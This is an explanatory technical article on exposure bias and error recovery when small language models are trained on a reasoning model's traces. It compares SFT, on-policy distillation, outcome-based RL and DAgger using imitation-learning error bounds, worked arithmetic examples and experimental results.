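# Exposure bias and error recovery in students trained on reasoning-model traces

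## How a student learns from a reasoning model's traces

Exposure bias is a mismatch between the text a language model continues during training and the text it has to continue in use. It arises when a model trained on text from another source has to continue its own. In one common case, developers train a model (the student, usually smaller) to reproduce the step-by-step working that a strong reasoning model (the teacher) writes before its answers. The student trains by continuing the teacher's working, but in use it has to continue its own, which sooner or later contains a mistake that the teacher would not have made.

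The student's ability to recover from a mistake and reach a right answer matters to anyone who wants to use it on long tasks. It also matters philosophically, because people tend to see recovery from a setback as a sign that a system is pursuing a goal.

### Tokens, states and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The text so far is the *state*: the question plus everything that follows it, including, in tasks with tools, the model's actions and the results that came back. The rule that turns a state into probabilities for the next token is the *policy*. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

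$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Exposure bias concerns the part to the right of the bar, where the earlier tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ may come from a different source in training than in use.

### How a reasoning teacher comes about

A reasoning model writes a *trace*, a stretch of working that can run to thousands of tokens, before it gives its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the fullest published accounts of how to make such a model. The researchers started with a base model, gave it questions with checkable answers and told it to reason before answering, but showed it no examples of good reasoning.

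For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked each final answer (and the format) and assigned a reward $r_i$. The training algorithm then compared every attempt with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The update makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative, within limits on how far one update may move the policy. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

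This is outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), which scores only the result of an attempt and gives every token in it the same score. A mistake that the model later corrected is therefore reinforced as much as the correction. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Others adopted the approach, and *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls RL from checkable rewards the standard way to turn a base model into a strong reasoner in a single domain.

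### Copying the traces

DeepSeek then used its model's output to train students, as described in the company's longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team took a checkpoint from partway through training, sampled several responses to each question and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added 200,000 of other kinds. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens each. They trained open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on this collection, without RL.

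The student is trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model gives to a fixed example text. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how SFT on teacher traces amounts to imitating the teacher. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's whole distribution over responses, which means minimising the divergence between the two distributions. One term in that divergence depends only on the teacher, so training the student doesn't affect it and it can be dropped. The other term is a sum over every response the teacher could write. There are far too many to enumerate, so developers use a sampled response $\hat{y}$ instead. The quantity to minimise is then $-\log p_{\text{student}}(\hat{y} \mid x)$, which is the SFT loss.

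That loss trains the student to predict the teacher's token $t$ given the teacher's tokens up to $t-1$. If the student puts most of its probability on a wrong token, it is penalized at that position, but its next prediction still starts from the teacher's correct token. When the student generates text in use, a wrong token stays in the context and the student has to continue from it.

The problem is older than reasoning models. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that one wrong choice can put a model in a part of the state space that was absent from its training, where it makes more bad choices. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the term "exposure bias" for the mismatch that arises when a model is trained only on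 words from its training data and never on its own predictions.

Yan and colleagues tested for this mismatch by having their own student answer questions from its training set, cutting off each answer at one and a half times the length of the teacher's solution. The longer the teacher's solution, the larger the share of answers that hit the limit. So the student departs from its teacher even on familiar questions, and does so more often when the solutions are long. But length is a loose proxy for error, because an answer that hits the limit may ramble without containing a mistake.

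### One wrong number

In a constructed example, the problem is 500 − 17 × 24. The teacher's traces differ in wording but follow roughly the same steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408, and 500 − 408 = 92. The student, which is a little worse at arithmetic, reaches 340 + 68 and writes 398, a number that appears in none of the teacher's traces for this problem.

The student now has to continue from a state that includes 398. It may well write "500 − 398 = 102". That subtraction is correct, and every other step after the slip can be too, but the answer still comes out wrong. Or the student may correct the slip by writing "wait, 340 + 68 is 408" and arrive at 92.

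When a student makes an error partway through a trace, the SFT data contain no example of how to continue from that exact text. The student can still recover, because neural networks generalise to new text, and nearly every long text is new, including a fresh trace from the teacher. Recovery depends on whether the student's training on other text carries over to text that contains an error.

Other methods would train on the slip directly. Under outcome-based RL, the attempt that ends in 102 scores below its group (provided some other attempt succeeds), and training makes all its tokens less probable, including the correct 340. If another of the 16 attempts also wrote 398 but caught the error and reached 92, training makes that whole attempt more probable. Under *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores it token by token. A competent teacher gives 398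 a very low probability but may not give 102 a low one. *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanatory article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows a student treating a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong turns but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the preceding text. Such scores can locate a mistake without training the student to correct it.

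### Three choices behind "on-policy"

Training is *on-policy* when the states come from the model being trained, and *off-policy* otherwise. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, apply "on-policy" strictly, so an attempt by an earlier version of the student is off-policy for the current version. It stays off-policy even if the teacher scores it again, because its states still come from the earlier version. If the student adds one new step to a replayed teacher history, the states in that history are still off-policy because they come from the teacher.

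Even in this strict sense, the word specifies only who produces the states, not who supplies the target action (the token that training pushes the student towards) or whether the signal is a demonstration, a teacher's probabilities or a reward.

Scheduled sampling, an early remedy for exposure bias, shows why the target needs separate attention. At each token, Bengio and colleagues chose at random whether the model would continue from the true previous token or from its own prediction, and they used the model's predictions more often as training went on. The target was always the next word of the reference text. Ranzato and colleagues point out that if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again. In the arithmetic example, a student that has just written 398 would get "500 − 408" as its target, even though 408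 appears nowhere in its own working.

On an image-captioning test, scheduled sampling raised a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6, but feeding the model its own predictions throughout training cut the score to 11.2. Training a model on states it produced itself can therefore do harm. Bengio and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning from the output of a model that cannot yet do the task. The misaligned targets may also have caused it, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

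A teacher that responds to the student's actual state avoids the misalignment. DAgger, an older algorithm for learning from an expert, uses the same idea. Yan and colleagues tried a mixed form, in which the student starts a solution, is stopped at a random point, and the teacher writes the rest as a demonstration. But the teacher may face a distribution mismatch too, when it reads the student's work. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) argues that a student's errors and unfamiliar habits make the teacher's token-level guidance less reliable. It proposes first training the teacher by RL to reach correct answers from the student's half-finished attempts, which improved the students' average results over ordinary on-policy distillation.

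The main methods differ as follows.

| Method | Who produces the states | Who supplies the target action | Form of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher traces | Teacher | Teacher | Demonstration: a fixed text to copy |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher | Teacher's probabilities at each token of the student's attempt |
| Outcome-based RL | Student | Nobody; the student's own tokens become more or less probable | Reward for the final result |

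The training signals also differ in how much information they give the student. Thinking Machines compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns who won but not which move decided the game. Copying a teacher's traces is like watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is closer to having someone grade each of the novice's own moves.

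Developers now combine all of these methods. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, followed by RL, the training of twelve specialist teachers, and on-policy distillation of all twelve into one model. *Motif 3* (2026) reports six specialist teachers from RL and one from SFT, also distilled into a single student. Such a model's ability to recover from errors could have come from any stage, so the model is poor evidence about any one row of the table.

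### Mistakes the teacher already made

Reasoning traces can contain mistakes, because outcome-based RL rewards a correct final answer even if some of the steps before it were wrong. DeepSeek's model came to second-guess itself often during this training. Guo and colleagues show an intermediate version working on an equation with nested square roots, where it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts over. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the count of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold during training.

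That count is a rough measure, because the ten words include "but" and "however" and the responses grew longer over the same period. A "wait" also doesn't always mark an error. The last equation printed before the "aha moment" is correct, and in a sample from the students' training data, "Wait, that seems too simplified" begins a check that finds nothing wrong.

Still, the students do train on some real recovery. DeepSeek kept only responses with correct answers, so when a trace contains a slip, the teacher has usually gone on to fix it. But the slips occur where the teacher tends to make them, and the repairs are ones the teacher was able to make. SFT also raises the probability of every token in the trace, so the student learns to write the slip along with the correction. A student might learn a general habit of checking from these traces, one that would catch an error such as 340 + 68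 = 398. It might equally learn to write "wait" where teachers write it and then confirm the wrong sum.

Benchmark scores don't show whether a student can learn to recover from mistakes by copying a teacher's recoveries or must practise on its own mistakes. One result in *DeepSeek-R1* seems to favour copying: a 32-billion-parameter student trained on the traces scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored 47.0% after large-scale RL of its own. But in figures from Alibaba's Qwen team that Thinking Machines reproduces, a student that had already copied a teacher improved from 55.0% on the same exam to 67.6% with further RL, or to 74.4% with on-policy distillation. These are all final scores, and a student can score high by rarely making mistakes, so they give little evidence of how well it recovers from one.

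## Why copying can compound errors: the quadratic bound and DAgger

Final scores don't measure how much one error damages the rest of a trace. Imitation-learning theory gives a worst-case bound on that damage, which researchers derived long before reasoning models existed, while training programs to drive and play video games. They call the teacher the *expert*, the student the *learner*, and training the learner on recorded demonstrations *behaviour cloning*. SFT on teacher traces is behaviour cloning applied to text.

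### The cost of a first mistake

Take a task of H steps, each of which costs between 0 (all is well) and 1 (as bad as possible). The expert always takes the same action in the same state. The learner has copied it imperfectly: on the states that the expert visits, which are the only ones in the training data, it picks a different action with probability ε per step. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's extra cost can grow with the square of the horizon. With J for the expected total cost of a run, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the result in a form equivalent to this:

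$$J(\text{learner}) - J(\text{expert}) \le \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}$$

The derivation follows the learner up to its first mistake. Until then it has taken the same actions as the expert, so it is still in the expert's states, where its error rate is ε. The chance that it has made a first mistake by step t is therefore at most tε. After that mistake it may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and the assumptions put no limit on how badly it does there. The worst case charges the full cost of 1 for the mistaken step and for every step that remains. So the learner's expected extra cost at step t is at most tε, and over the whole task it is at most

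$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} t\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon H^2$$

One factor of H comes from the number of steps where a mistake can occur, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. The minimum includes H because each of the H steps adds at most 1 to the total.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 1000, the bound is 1000 steps, the entire task. If a slip is equally likely at every step and the learner never recovers from one, the expected loss is smaller, about 368, because the first slip often comes late or not at all. But ε is an average over the task. A learner that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 999 right in the expert's states, also has an ε of 0.001, and it can fail at all 1000 steps.

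Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it, and errs with probability ε when that earlier item is correct. When it has to work from its own outputs, its expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

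For the same ε and H, that is about 284 mistakes, compared with one if the learner is given the correct previous item each time. Running parity (whether the count so far is odd or even) behaves this way because one slip makes every later entry wrong until a second slip happens to correct it.

These are worst cases and constructed cases, and a real learner may do much better. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) cloned experts on seven standard control tasks from 25 demonstrations each, and the clones mostly scored close to the experts. On a simulated walker, for example, the clone scored 5349 and the expert 5496. Adding the clone's own previous action as an input lowered its walker score to 4451 (with a wide spread) but made little difference on most of the other tasks.

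The previous action can predict the next one so well that a learner relies on it too much. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained on human driving. People brake for many moments in a row, so "braking a moment ago" is an excellent predictor of "braking now", and a learner that relies on it scores well on the demonstrations. On the road, if the car brakes once by mistake, that braking leads it to predict more braking, and it keeps braking. A language model is far more exposed to this kind of feedback, since everything in its context after the question may be its own earlier output.

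### Asking the expert about the learner's states

More expert demonstrations don't fix the problem, because they still cover only the states the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to run the learner and have the expert say what to do in the states it reaches. Their algorithm, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), works as follows.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first learner on the recording.
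2. Run a mixture of the two. At each step the expert acts with probability β and the learner acts otherwise.
3. Record every state that the mixture visits.
4. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, whoever was in control at the time.
5. Add these labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds, and train a new learner on the whole collection.
6. Lower β and go back to step 2. At the end, keep whichever learner did best in validation.

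The learner's bad action shapes the next state, but it never becomes a training target. The expert's share of control, β, is optional after the first round. It helps because early learners are poor and would otherwise fill the data with states that a better learner will never visit. The theory only requires the average of β to approach zero over many rounds.

Each new policy visits different states, which changes the states it is scored on, so it isn't obvious that this process should converge. Ross and colleagues address this with a result from online learning, the study of predictors that must commit to a choice before they see how it will be scored. In each round, DAgger commits to a policy, and the score is how often that policy disagrees with the expert on the states it leads to. Retraining on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best over all past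 rounds. For suitable loss functions, this strategy has *no regret*, meaning its average score over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight.

Suppose some policy within the learner's capacity disagrees with the expert at a rate of only ε on the states pooled from all rounds. Then the policies DAgger produced have an average error rate of about ε, with each policy measured on the states it visits. At least one of them does no worse than the average, so its error rate on its own states is at most about ε, whereas cloning controls the error rate only on the expert's states.

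The argument requires a strongly convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), but a neural network's loss isn't strongly convex. Also, the policy that is best in hindsight may still be bad if no single policy can do well on such a mixed collection of states. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) cites a proof by Cheng and Boots that DAgger can satisfy the no-regret guarantee and still fail to settle on a policy with low loss.

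### What u measures

A low error rate in the learner's own states is useful only if each remaining error is cheap. Ross and colleagues capture the price of an error in a constant, u: the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert then takes over. Their improved bound is

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uH\varepsilon$$

The proof uses a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. It takes H such moves to turn an all-expert run into an all-learner run. The chance of disagreement averages ε per move, so together the moves add at most uHε. For the policy that DAgger finds, the bound has an additional constant that doesn't grow with H, and the theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH.

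With ε = 0.001, H = 1000 and u = 5, the new bound is 5 and the old one is 1000. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u is about 1000 and the two bounds are the same. The comparison also favors DAgger a little, because the old ε is the error rate in the expert's states and the new ε is the error rate in the learner's. If the learner erred ten times as often in its own states, the new bound would be 50.

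u describes how recoverable the task is for the expert, not how resilient the learner is. Three toy tasks from Spencer and colleagues show the difference. In each, one good state has a cost of 0, and every other state has a cost of 1 per step. The expert takes one action in the good state and a different action everywhere else.

| After a wrong action, the expert | Worst-case extra cost for cloning | Worst-case extra cost for DAgger |
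|---|---|---|
| returns to the good state in one step | order εH² | order εH |
| needs k steps to return | order εH² | order kεH |
| can never return | order εH² | order εH² |

In the easiest of these tasks u is 1, yet the cloned learner can still do as badly as in the hopeless one. Its demonstrations show only the good state, so it has never seen the action that leads back there, and it can stay one move away for the rest of the run. A small u therefore means that the expert can recover with little loss, but it doesn't tell us whether the learner can recover.

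The learner's own skill at recovery affects the improved bound through ε, which now covers the states the learner strays into. If it strays and doesn't recover, it keeps disagreeing with the expert at every step, and each disagreement adds to ε. DAgger lowers ε by training on the states the learner strays into. Some condition like a small u is also necessary. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid H² growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert throughout.

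### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, the program had to steer a kart at fixed speed around a track floating in space. The kart could fall off at any point, and the game then put it back in the middle of the track. A human supplied the correct joystick position for each image. The program computed its steering as a linear function of the pixels in a 25-by-19 version of the screen. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1000 labelled images.

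Cloning didn't improve as the researchers added laps driven by the expert. Those laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. With an earlier method of Ross and Bagnell's, which randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of each move exactly. The learner received only features of the screen and of its recent actions, and predicted separately for each of four buttons whether to press it. The stages were random and fairly easy, averaged 4200 to 4300 units in length, and had a 60-second limit. Each of the 20 rounds added 5000 labelled moments.

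Cloning stagnated here as well because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the data contained no example of Mario standing right against one. The cloned learner would walk into an obstacle and stay there. DAgger recorded those stuck positions and collected the planner's actions for getting out of them. Its best version, in which the planner's share of control started at 100% and halved each round, covered an average of 3030 units per stage. Giving the learner full control after the first round gave 2980, perhaps because the early data then held too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

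In both games, the learners failed through the mechanism the theory describes, whether the expert was a human or a planner. But these learners were very limited. A linear controller can't reproduce what a planner does with the game's internal state, however many demonstrations it gets, so some errors were certain and the outcome depended on how the learner reacted to them. The experiments are weaker evidence about a learner with the capacity to copy its expert almost perfectly.

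A third test, on handwriting, comes closer to language. The program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training with the previous letter always correct gave 83.6% accuracy per letter, and DAgger raised that to 85.5%. A modest gain makes sense because a wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input. The program still has the image of the next letter, and the correct label for it doesn't depend on the previous guess. A line of working in a mathematics problem depends much more heavily on the line above it.

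### The same terms in a reasoning trace

The vocabulary carries over to traces with some choices along the way.

| Term | In the games | In a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| State | The current screen, for Mario with some recent history | The question and everything written so far |
| Action | A steering angle or a set of buttons | The next token, or the next line of working |
| Expert | Human driver or planner | Teacher |
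| Learner | Linear controller | Student |
| H | Number of control decisions | Number of tokens or lines |
| ε | How often the learner's action differs from the expert's | How often the student's next step differs from what the teacher would write there |
| Cost | Falls, or distance not covered | A wrong final answer |
| u | The most that one bad move can cost if the expert then takes the controls | The largest drop in the chance of a right answer when the student writes one wrong step and the teacher finishes |

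Tokens are an awkward unit for ε. A teacher samples its words, so two of its own traces will differ in phrasing at many points while agreeing on all the arithmetic. The derivation above assumed an expert with one right action per state, and lines of working fit that assumption better than tokens do. (Later analyses allow for random experts and for the loss that SFT really uses, and some of them reach milder conclusions about compounding.)

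The formula also changes because a trace is scored as right or wrong only once, at the end, so its total loss is at most 1, whereas a kart can fall off at any moment of a lap. The first-mistake argument then bounds the added chance of failure by Hε, capped at 1, which is the old bound of εH² divided by H. If we divide the worked example by 1000 in the same way, cloning could fail on every problem, while u becomes 0.005 and the improved bound allows an added failure rate of half a percentage point. The cloning bound now grows linearly with trace length instead of quadratically, so a longer trace still carries more risk, and the gap between the two bounds still depends on u.

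In the earlier arithmetic example, where the student wrote 398 for 340 + 68, DAgger would have the teacher write the next step. A good teacher would correct the sum, and the student would train on that correction with its own error still in the context. If the student then wrote "500 − 398 = 102", DAgger would count a second disagreement even though the subtraction is correct, because the teacher would have corrected the sum instead. On-policy distillation also trains on states the student reaches, but it grades the student's tokens rather than providing a continuation to copy.

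*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to language models that fix software bugs. Each action is a whole turn, including its reasoning and tool call, and the teacher and student share control turn by turn, as in the original algorithm. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. The table shows the share of 466 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that the models solved.

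| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The 4B student leads on-policy distillation by about 18 tasks, a real but modest improvement. Like other final scores, these scores don't measure error recovery separately.

A second measurement bears more directly on the theory. Li and colleagues let the 4B student work on its own and measured how far its token probabilities were from the teacher's in the states it reached (by reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree). Under SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose slowly to 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Past a certain point, then, more SFT on the teacher's trajectories made the student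 less like its teacher in the states it reached on its own. The rebound is small and does not resemble the quadratic worst case.

### Where the fit is poor

When a driver steers back to the middle of the track, the next image shows no sign of the swerve. A student can revise a trace only by adding to it, so the 398 stays in the context after the correction, and the student writes every later step with both numbers in its context. Ross and colleagues argue that u stays small when the expert can return, within a few steps, to the kind of state it would have been in without the mistake. Strictly speaking, a trace that contains a slip never returns to such a state, but in practice u can still be small if the teacher's later steps use the corrected number and ignore the wrong one. After a mistake that can't be repaired, such as a student submitting a wrong final answer or an agent deleting the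 only copy of a file, u is as large as it can be.

The other weak point is that the theory treats whatever the expert does as the standard, in any state. A human driver looking at a picture of a kart near the edge can usually meet that standard, but a teacher model that has to continue 3000 tokens of a weaker model's confused algebra may not. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects to DAgger for language-model agents because teachers make mistakes too, and because many actions turn out to be right or wrong only later, when a tool responds or the task ends. In the bound, u is large when the teacher can't rescue the student's attempt, even if a better teacher could repair it easily.

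Li and colleagues use the mixture of teacher and student partly because weak students often fail early in a long task. Under on-policy distillation, the teacher then supervises attempts that can no longer succeed. After about 3000 training samples, their 4B student solved 20% of a 100-task subset with DAgger and 13% with on-policy distillation.

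## When theory says imitation does not compound errors

The quadratic bound is stated in terms of the learner's error rate ε. It doesn't specify how low training can push that rate, or whether the remaining errors fall in many runs or only a few. For example, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the worst case Ross and Bagnell constructed, cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration, so the errors that would compound never occur. Later theorists therefore studied how much performance a learner loses for a given number of demonstrations. Depending on the assumptions, this loss grows with the square of the horizon or doesn't grow with it.

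### The H² barrier and known transitions

The pessimistic result comes from Rajaraman and colleagues, who considered tasks with |S| states and N demonstrations, where the expert may follow a different rule at every step. For any learning algorithm, some task of this kind makes the expected loss at least of the order

$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}$$

At each step, the learner has a chance of up to roughly |S|/N of landing in a state where it has never seen the expert act, so the chance that this has happened at least once by step t is about |S|t/N. If a wrong guess ruins the rest of the run, adding up these chances over all steps gives the formula, up to a constant. This is the same sum as in the quadratic bound, with |S|/N in place of ε. A task twice as long then requires four times as many demonstrations.

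Querying the expert doesn't remove the barrier, because some states remain unvisited after N episodes of practice. In those states, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads. This is consistent with DAgger's better bound, because u, the largest loss one mistake can cause when the expert then takes over, can be as large as H.

The loss shrinks if the learner knows the task's transitions, meaning which state follows each action. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm that copies the expert in states the demonstrations cover and uses the known transitions to plan elsewhere. Its loss grows as H^{3/2} instead of H², a tenfold improvement for a 100-step task. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can do better in general once a task has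 three or more states. The paper explains the gain with the example of a driver who has gone off the road and can't get back without knowing what the steering wheel does.

In text generation, each new state is the old text with one token added, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. This transition is known and deterministic, so a developer can let a student write as many attempts as the budget allows and see exactly which states it reaches.

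Knowing the transitions can help get a car back on the road, but it doesn't do enough to help a student recover in a trace, where a slip such as 398 for 340 + 68 can't be erased. The student knows what its text will look like after it adds "wait, 340 + 68 is 408", but not whether that text is more likely to end in a right answer. |S| is also a problem because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different texts of ten tokens. When a model uses tools, even the transitions are partly unknown, because it can't predict exactly what a web page or a test run will return.

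Known transitions simplify the analysis. Because nothing intervenes between one token and the next, *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole response as a single action, with a horizon of 1. The optimistic results about imitation also come from comparing whole runs instead of single steps.

### A guarantee without the horizon

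Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT loss. Training with this loss fits a distribution over whole traces by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method with known guarantees. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2_{\text{Hel}}\left(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\right) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

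The symbols have the following meanings.

- π* is the expert's policy and π̂ is the learner's. P with either of them above it is the distribution over complete runs when that policy acts alone.
- D²_Hel is the squared Hellinger distance. For each possible run, take the square roots of its two probabilities, subtract, square the difference, and add up the results. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common.
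- Π is the policy class, the set of all policies that training could return, and |Π| is how many there are.
- n is the number of demonstrations.
- δ is the chance we accept that the demonstrations happened to be misleading.

The horizon doesn't appear. To turn the distance into a loss of performance, let R be the largest total cost that a run can incur. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, Foster and colleagues show that the learner's extra cost is at most 4R times the squared distance, which gives

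$$J(\text{learner}) - J(\text{expert}) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Suppose the class has a million policies, δ is 0.01, and there are 10,000 demonstrations. For a task that is marked right or wrong at the end, R is 1, and the learner fails at most 1.5 percentage points more often than the expert, whether the traces are 100 tokens long or 100,000. The guarantee is weaker if the expert chooses its actions at random, as a teacher that samples its tokens does. The gap between learner and expert may then shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound still doesn't depend on H as long as R is fixed.

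These numbers don't carry over to real models. A network with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has so many possible settings that log |Π| is about 89 billion. With 800,000 examples, the size of DeepSeek's distillation set, the formula gives an upper bound of over 200,000 on the squared distance, which can't exceed 2 anyway. More refined measures of a class's size can lower the bound. The result is better evidence about how the error scales with length than about its size.

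### Why the errors don't compound

An average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, one learner might make one error in every run, while another might get every step wrong in one run out of 1,000 and make no errors in the rest. The quadratic bound has to allow for the first learner. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that a run contains any disagreement, which is 100% for the first learner and 0.1% for the second.

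The probability that the learner and the expert disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is in control, because both see the same states until they first disagree. A bound on this probability for the expert's runs, which supply the training data, therefore also holds for the learner's runs without an extra factor of H.

The argument assigns the full loss R to any run that contains a disagreement, regardless of what the learner does afterwards. The guarantee therefore relies on first mistakes being rare, and it applies equally to a learner that can never recover from a mistake and one that always does.

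### Where the H² went

The two results agree because R and log |Π| can each contain a factor of H. If each step can add a loss of up to 1, then R = H. If the policy has a separate, unrelated rule for each step, the learner has H rules to learn, so log |Π| grows in proportion to H. The table shows how the bound for a deterministic expert depends on the horizon in these cases.

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate rule for each step |
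|---|---|---|
| One right-or-wrong score per run | No growth | H |
| A cost at every step | H | H² |

The H² barrier belongs in the bottom right corner. A language model that solves mathematics problems seems to belong in the top left, since a transformer uses the same parameters at every position and the answer gets a single score. Foster and colleagues show that in the left-hand column, querying the expert can't improve on cloning in the worst case, even when every mistake is easy to repair. DAgger can still help where each step has its own rule.

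Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training new neural networks to imitate expert networks with the same architecture. On a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, with normalised rewards, the clone's loss did not increase significantly as the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps. The loss did rise with length on a language task, where a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the more complex policy needed to keep track of more brackets, which makes log |Π| grow even though the parameters are shared. Their evidence is indirect: a measure based on the size of the expert's weights also rose with length. But the point probably applies to reasoning too, where problems with longer solutions are often harder at each step.

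### A student too small for its teacher

All these guarantees assume that the expert's policy is in Π, meaning that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. Theorists call this assumption *realizability* and its failure *misspecification*. A student with 1.5 billion parameters almost certainly can't exactly reproduce a teacher hundreds of times its size.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error can then grow with the horizon, H, again. Suppose the best available student is at a squared Hellinger distance d from the teacher. Next-token training can pick a student whose squared distance is on the order of dH, up to the maximum possible, no matter how many demonstrations it gets.

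In a constructed example, the teacher writes 1,000-token traces and always makes the same choices, and training can produce only one of two students.

- Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 99.9% of problems. On the rest, it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of only 1%.
- Student B gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 99.6% on every problem.

The average loss per trace is 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for A and 1,000 × (−ln 0.996) ≈ 4.0 for B, so training picks B, even though A reproduces 99.9% of the teacher's traces and B reproduces only 0.996^1000, or 1.8%. This happens because the loss adds up a penalty for every token, and the few traces A gets badly wrong add more to the average than B's small errors on every token.

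Changing the loss function doesn't fully remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that sums per-token losses can suffer a factor of H in the worst case, and their proof also covers some interactive algorithms. A different estimator, which compares the probabilities of whole traces, avoids the factor but is impractical to compute. The proof for per-token losses in general uses a case where the best student's distance from the teacher is exponentially small, so it's weak evidence about the size of the effect in practice.

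*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) argues that the growth comes from the choice of distance. If we measure the student by KL divergence over whole traces, which SFT minimises on average, the misfit no longer grows by a factor of H relative to the best student. The error due to limited data still grows with H, but more data can reduce it. In the example, though, B is the better student by KL divergence and still almost never finishes a trace as the teacher would. A KL divergence of 4 is too large to guarantee anything about the share of right answers.

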